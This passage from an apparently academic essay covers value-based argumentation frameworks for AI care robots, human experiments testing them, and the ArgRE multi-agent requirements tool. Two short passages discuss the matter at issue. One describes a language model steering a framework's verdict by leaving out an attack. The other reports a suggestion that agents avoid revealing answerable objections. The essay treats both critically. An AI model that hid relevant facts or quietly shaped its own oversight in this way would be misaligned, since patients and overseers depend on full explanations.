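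A designer could put the framework's verdict in the language model's prompt, but the verdict would then be one of many influences on the robot's action. The designer can test how strong that influence is by reversing the ranking and changing nothing else. If the verdict changes to keeping the matter private and the robot still tells the doctor, the ranking did not determine its action.

The framework explains the robot's conduct only if the framework's output determines what the robot does. For example, the language model could draft the message to the doctor, and a separate program could send it only if the framework accepts argument a. This covers only the actions that pass through that program, so the language model might still mention the missed pill while chatting with the patient's daughter.

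The language model also keeps some control over the verdict if it supplies the inputs. If it left out the attack from d to c, the robot would stay silent under every ranking, and the explanation would cite the doctor's absence. Someone who knew about the on-call line could spot the omission by inspecting the graph, which would be much harder if the language model had made the whole decision internally. Fixing the ranking and the labelling rules before the case arises would further reduce the model's influence, but it would still choose which arguments and attacks to include.

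## How the frameworks fare when tested on people and in software

Even if the care robot has the right arguments, attacks, value labels and ranking, the patient whose ranking it used might still reject the VAF's verdict. Only a few researchers have tested whether people's judgments of arguments match the verdicts of these frameworks.

### Four experiments on value-based frameworks

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments with a total of 256 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, none of whom had studied logic or argumentation theory.

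| | Participants | Dispute | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | May a diabetic take an acquaintance's insulin? (four arguments) | Assign values to the arguments, compare the values, say which arguments defeat which, and pick the winners. |
| 2 | 62 | the same | The same, but rate each value from 1 to 10 and add any missing argument. |
| 3 | 56 | Should a court convict on illegally obtained evidence? (two arguments) | Pick the winner, identify attacks and values, and compare the values. |
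| 4 | 74 | Two mirror-image criminal cases (three arguments each) | Pick the winners, identify the values, and rate each value from 1 to 5. |

In the first three experiments, the researchers built a framework from each participant's answers and checked how well it predicted which arguments the participant accepted. They compared Dung's semantics, a VAF, and a rule that ignores attacks and accepts any argument that promotes the participant's preferred value.

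| Correct predictions | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung's semantics | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| VAF | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| preferred value only | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |

The researchers mainly conclude that people accepted arguments according to how important they considered the promoted value, regardless of the attacks between arguments. The first two experiments support this only weakly. In the first, the differences are within the margin of error, and in the second, the VAF did better than the simple rule. The researchers suspect that having people rate each value separately caused these results, because when people do this, they do not always give the higher number to the one they would choose. A care robot that asks a patient to score safety and autonomy out of ten could have the same problem.

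None of the three methods predicts much in the insulin dispute. If the scores count each argument separately, someone who ignored all the participants' answers about values and defeats, and simply guessed that everyone would accept A and C, would have been right about 75% of the time in the first experiment and 74% in the second. (One could only pick this guess after seeing the results.)

The insulin dispute also shows how far people's graphs can differ from a designer's. The experiments used arguments A to D from Bench-Capon's version, in which nothing attacks D, the argument that someone too poor to pay need not replace the insulin. A VAF therefore accepts D under every ranking of values, but only 1% of participants accepted it in the first experiment and 4% in the second. When the second experiment invited participants to add arguments, 19 responded, and 11 of them argued against D or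 for replacing the insulin. One pointed out that Carla might run out too, which is close to the objection that Bench-Capon later adds as F. Participants also disagreed with Bench-Capon's value labels. He links C, the argument about compensation, to property alone, but only 21% of participants in the second experiment did so, while 44% linked it to life alone and 27% to both.

### When an overridden objection should still stand

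The third experiment is the clearest test, because most participants read the graph as intended. Argument A is that the court should convict X because the evidence shows X committed the crime. Argument B is that the court cannot use the evidence because it was obtained illegally. Of the participants, 70% saw an attack from B to A and only 18% saw one from A to B. Large majorities linked A to the value of evidence and B to the legality of the process.

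A VAF accepts B under every ranking, and also accepts A if evidence ranks above legality. Yet 45% of participants accepted only A, 27% accepted only B, and 14% accepted both.

The researchers examined 27 people who agreed with the value labels and ranked evidence at least as high as legality. Only six answered as a VAF predicts. The researchers hypothesize that a failed attack leaves the conflict in place, so people who rank evidence higher accept A and reject B, while people who rank the values equally accept B. They report that 23 of the 27 fit this hypothesis, but they count everyone who accepted at most one argument. Only 13 gave the answer the hypothesis predicts for their ranking, which is more than twice as many as fit the VAF.

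This hypothesis gives the same verdicts as reversal, Amgoud and Vesic's alternative to deleting attacks, so the experiment offers some support for their objection to deletion. However, the questionnaire asked which argument participants would accept "as the winner". A VAF also accepts objections that one acknowledges but overrides, and few people would call those winners. The wording could therefore explain why eight of the people who preferred evidence chose only A. It does not explain why nine people who thought the two values equally important also chose only A, since under a VAF they should have rejected A.

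In the fourth experiment, each case had a chain of three arguments in which C attacks B and B attacks A. In one case, the arguments were that a piece of evidence clears X (A), that this evidence combined with a second piece shows X was responsible (B), and that the second piece was obtained illegally (C). The other case swapped acquittal and conviction. A VAF accepts C under every ranking of the values, but about two-thirds of the people who preferred evidence to legality did not accept it.

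No participant chose exactly the set of arguments that a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) predicts. This is a strict test, because the predicted sets contain two arguments and participants named only about one winner each. When the researchers counted any choice from the predicted set as a success, the VAF was right about 35% of the time. The simple rule based on the preferred value was right 77% of the time in one group and 64% in the other, which saw the cases in the opposite order.

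About a fifth of participants also ranked evidence and legality differently in the two cases, even though the graphs were identical. The changes tended to favour the accused, but only 15 people made them. If people adjust their rankings to suit the outcome they want, a ranking that a robot learns from one case may not apply to the next.

### Do people accept an argument once something defends it?

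Earlier experiments tested Dung's framework without values, and people's judgments came closer to its predictions. For *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and showed them arguments one at a time. In one set, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. The second attacks the first on the grounds that the battery was changed today, so it is working. The third attacks the second on the grounds that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

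Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six sets of arguments, the average rating was 5.9 for the first argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence. Reinstatement was therefore only partial, whereas Dung's semantics accepts the first argument equally before the attack and after the defence.

In a second study with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared this pattern with one in which two defenders contradict each other, like the nurse and the relative who report different times for the same pill. Confidence recovered just as well with the contradictory defenders. This favours preferred semantics, which accepts the defended argument, over grounded semantics, which does not. Disagreement about the time thus does not seem to make people doubt that the patient took the pill.

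Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruited 390 people for a larger follow-up. Their first experiment repeated the original procedure, and the first argument's average rating fell from 5.61 when it was shown alone to 5.21 after it had been attacked and defended. One proposed explanation was that seeing one objection prompts people to think of others. If so, showing all three arguments at once might have prevented the drop, but the average was about as low, at 5.12. Telling participants in advance what kinds of objection could arise raised their ratings at both stages, but the gap between the stages remained.

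Another explanation is that people see a different graph from the one the experimenters intended. "The battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, so someone could read the attack as mutual. The first argument would then not belong to every preferred extension, and a lower rating would be consistent with Dung's theory. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues conclude that the experiments do not yet show that people follow a principle such as "fewer attackers is better", which several newer semantics build in.

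The subject matter may explain part of the contrast with the VAF experiments. Few people care whether Alex's car halts, so they have little reason to resist a good objection, but they do care about life, property and punishing the guilty. The tasks also differed, since rating one conclusion is easier than deciding which arguments win in a whole dispute.

According to the review of earlier work in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Rosenfeld and Kraus found that a significant share of people accepted arguments that attacked each other, some perhaps because they wanted to seem impartial. Cramer and Guillaume found that, in more complex disputes, some people's answers matched grounded semantics and others' matched CF2, which allows a choice within an odd cycle.

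### A poor description or a demanding standard

These results can be read as showing either that a VAF describes human reasoning poorly or that it sets a standard people fail to meet. For the second reading, Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare VAFs with probability theory, which nobody abandons just because people misjudge probabilities.

The comparison with probability theory helps the VAF less than it might seem to, because probability theory has mathematical and practical support that does not depend on intuitions about particular cases. As Rahwan and colleagues point out, researchers have mostly defended argumentation semantics by showing that they give intuitively correct answers in a few examples or satisfy principles that themselves rest on intuition. If a researcher's intuition about the insulin case counts as evidence for a semantics, the students' intuitions should arguably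 count too. Someone who defends the VAF as a standard therefore needs a reason, independent of intuition, why a person who puts evidence first should still accept the objection about legality.

If the VAF is a poor description, a care robot should not use it to predict what a patient will accept, or to infer the patient's ranking of values from the arguments they accept. In the third experiment, 45% accepted only A, which no ranking can produce from the intended graph. A program looking for their ranking would find none, even though most people could easily say how the two values compared.

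If the VAF is a standard, the robot can keep using it, but it cannot assume that the patient would reach the same verdict from the same values. It has to explain the steps so that the patient can either come to agree or point to a missing argument. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest a modest role for experiments. A theory of good reasoning may differ from what people do, but people should be able to follow it without too much difficulty.

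Copying people's behaviour would be a mistake on either reading. Without the on-call line, a robot that followed its top value and ignored attacks would still tell the doctor, overriding the patient's request even though telling the doctor achieves nothing tonight. Some advice that follows from the experiments also concerns persuasion rather than good judgement. Because arguments never fully recover from an attack, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may do better to avoid discussions that could reveal an objection, even one they can answer. A care robot that took this advice would not mention that the doctor is away, although that fact is part of the explanation it owes the patient.

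### Argumentation between language-model agents

Working software offers a different kind of test. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, use Dung's theory to settle conflicts between language-model agents that negotiate the requirements for a new piece of software. The system works in five phases:

1. Five agents draft requirements from different viewpoints: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, and ethics and legal compliance.
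2. Agents with conflicting requirements debate in pairs for up to three rounds. The system turns the debate into a graph and computes which arguments to accept.
3. It arranges the accepted requirements in a hierarchy of goals.
4. It checks the hierarchy for structural errors, unsupported claims and compliance with industry standards.
5. It produces documents and test specifications that link back to the arguments.

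The graph contains proposals, critiques and refinements. A critique attacks the proposal it rejects, and a refinement attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers.

In an example about a self-driving car, the safety agent wants to allow 500 milliseconds for combining and checking sensor data, but the efficiency agent objects that the car replans every 30 milliseconds. After two revisions they agree on a fast check within 30 milliseconds, a slower check that runs in parallel, and a fallback. However, the accepted set then contains both the 500-millisecond limit and its replacement, which is unintended. The second revision defeats the first, and the efficiency agent's acceptance defeats its own critique, so nothing remains to defeat the original proposal and Dung's rules reinstate it. Cheng and colleagues merge the two requirements in the next phase and keep the old one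 as a record, although elsewhere they list it as rejected. A simpler solution would be to let each revision attack all earlier versions, so that a replaced requirement does not return when its replacement is itself replaced.

Tests of ArgRE covered five projects, including a self-driving car, a cash machine and a library system, with three runs of each. They compared ArgRE with two other multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev, and with a version of ArgRE that resolves conflicts by weighing priorities instead of using argumentation.

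| | MARE | iReDev | ArgRE without argumentation | ArgRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the agents' first drafts | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Applicable clauses of standards covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Verifiability (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.96 | 4.96 | 4.70 |
| Feasibility (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 | 4.60 |
| Quality of justification (out of 5) | not rated | not rated | 3.07 | 4.32 |

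ArgRE does as well or better on the first four measures without argumentation, so its advantage over MARE and iReDev must come mainly from the rest of its design. The drop in coverage from 98.2% to 84.7% falls just short of statistical significance. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the drop to rejected drafts that satisfied a clause that the later version omitted. They think the loss is often worth accepting for a traceable decision, but a carmaker would still have to find the missing safety clauses and put them back.

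The justification scores are the main evidence in favour of argumentation, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Three raters scored 21 pairs of requirements. They saw the graph and a history of each decision for ArgRE, but only the final list for the other version. Because they were comparing an explanation with no explanation, the scores don't show that a graph explains better than a written summary of the debate. Agreement between the raters was also low, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and ArgRE could reconstruct a complete history for only 41% of the requirements it accepted.

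All the runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might extract the arguments more reliably. The graphs were also easy cases, because debates in pairs produced no cycles, so grounded and preferred semantics always gave the same result. When Cheng and colleagues added a round in which agents attacked each other's accepted proposals, cycles appeared and the results depended on the semantics. Coverage was 78.3% under grounded semantics, which leaves these cycles unresolved, and 86.2% under preferred semantics with priorities to break them.

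Those priorities are the closest ArgRE comes to ranking values, but competing quality requirements are not the same as moral values. Speed and energy use are properties of a product, and engineers can often find a design that satisfies both sides, as the two agents did with the fast and slow checks. The patient's request for privacy allows no such compromise if the only options are telling and not telling. Some of ArgRE's viewpoints, such as privacy and ethical responsibility, overlap with moral values. But the designers, not the people the car or cash machine would affect, assigned these viewpoints to the agents and set the weights. Cheng and colleagues leave value-based frameworks for future work.

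### What the literature tests, and on what

In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner analysed 57 articles on value-based reasoning, drawn from three research databases and two workshops. The first VALE workshop supplied 16 of them, more than any other source. Many articles never define "value". Those that do mostly describe values as abstract principles that guide behaviour, and many refer to Schwartz's theory. But few use all ten of its original values, and leaving some out loses part of the theory's account of which values conflict.

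The articles represent values in four main ways, and a few combine two of them:

| Representation | Articles |
|---|---|
| a set of named values, which actions or changes of state may promote or demote | 36 |
| a function that scores a state or action for each value | 12 |
| a number | 4 |
| no explicit representation, only behaviour designed to fit the values | 4 |

The most common representation is thus the one that Montes and colleagues criticise when nothing gives the names a meaning.

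The limitation the articles mention most often is complexity, because comparing many outcomes on many values may take too long for a machine that has to act in real time. The second is that a method designed for one example may not work elsewhere. Morgan and Wyner call for realistic dilemmas and data for comparing methods. They also find it unclear how values relate to goals, where preferences between values come from, and whether those preferences should stay fixed as circumstances change.

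Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, describe two prototype web tools for consulting the public on policy. In one, citizens say whether they accept each part of a government proposal, including its predicted consequences and the values it is claimed to promote. In the other, citizens build their own proposal, and the tool then presents critical questions about it. Both tools help people argue but don't decide anything for them.

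Most of the evidence for value-based argumentation comes from theorems about the frameworks and from worked examples, usually with a dozen arguments or fewer. CAVA has no implementation yet, and the programs that detect values in text still make many mistakes. ArgRE is working software, but it ranks no moral values, and its designers have tested it only on case studies. Morgan and Wyner describe no deployed system in which a ranking of values over arguments controls what a machine does to real people. The medical cases that Osman's group is collecting with Hospital del Mar could supply some of the realistic data they ask for, since researchers could compare a framework's verdicts with doctors' judgements.
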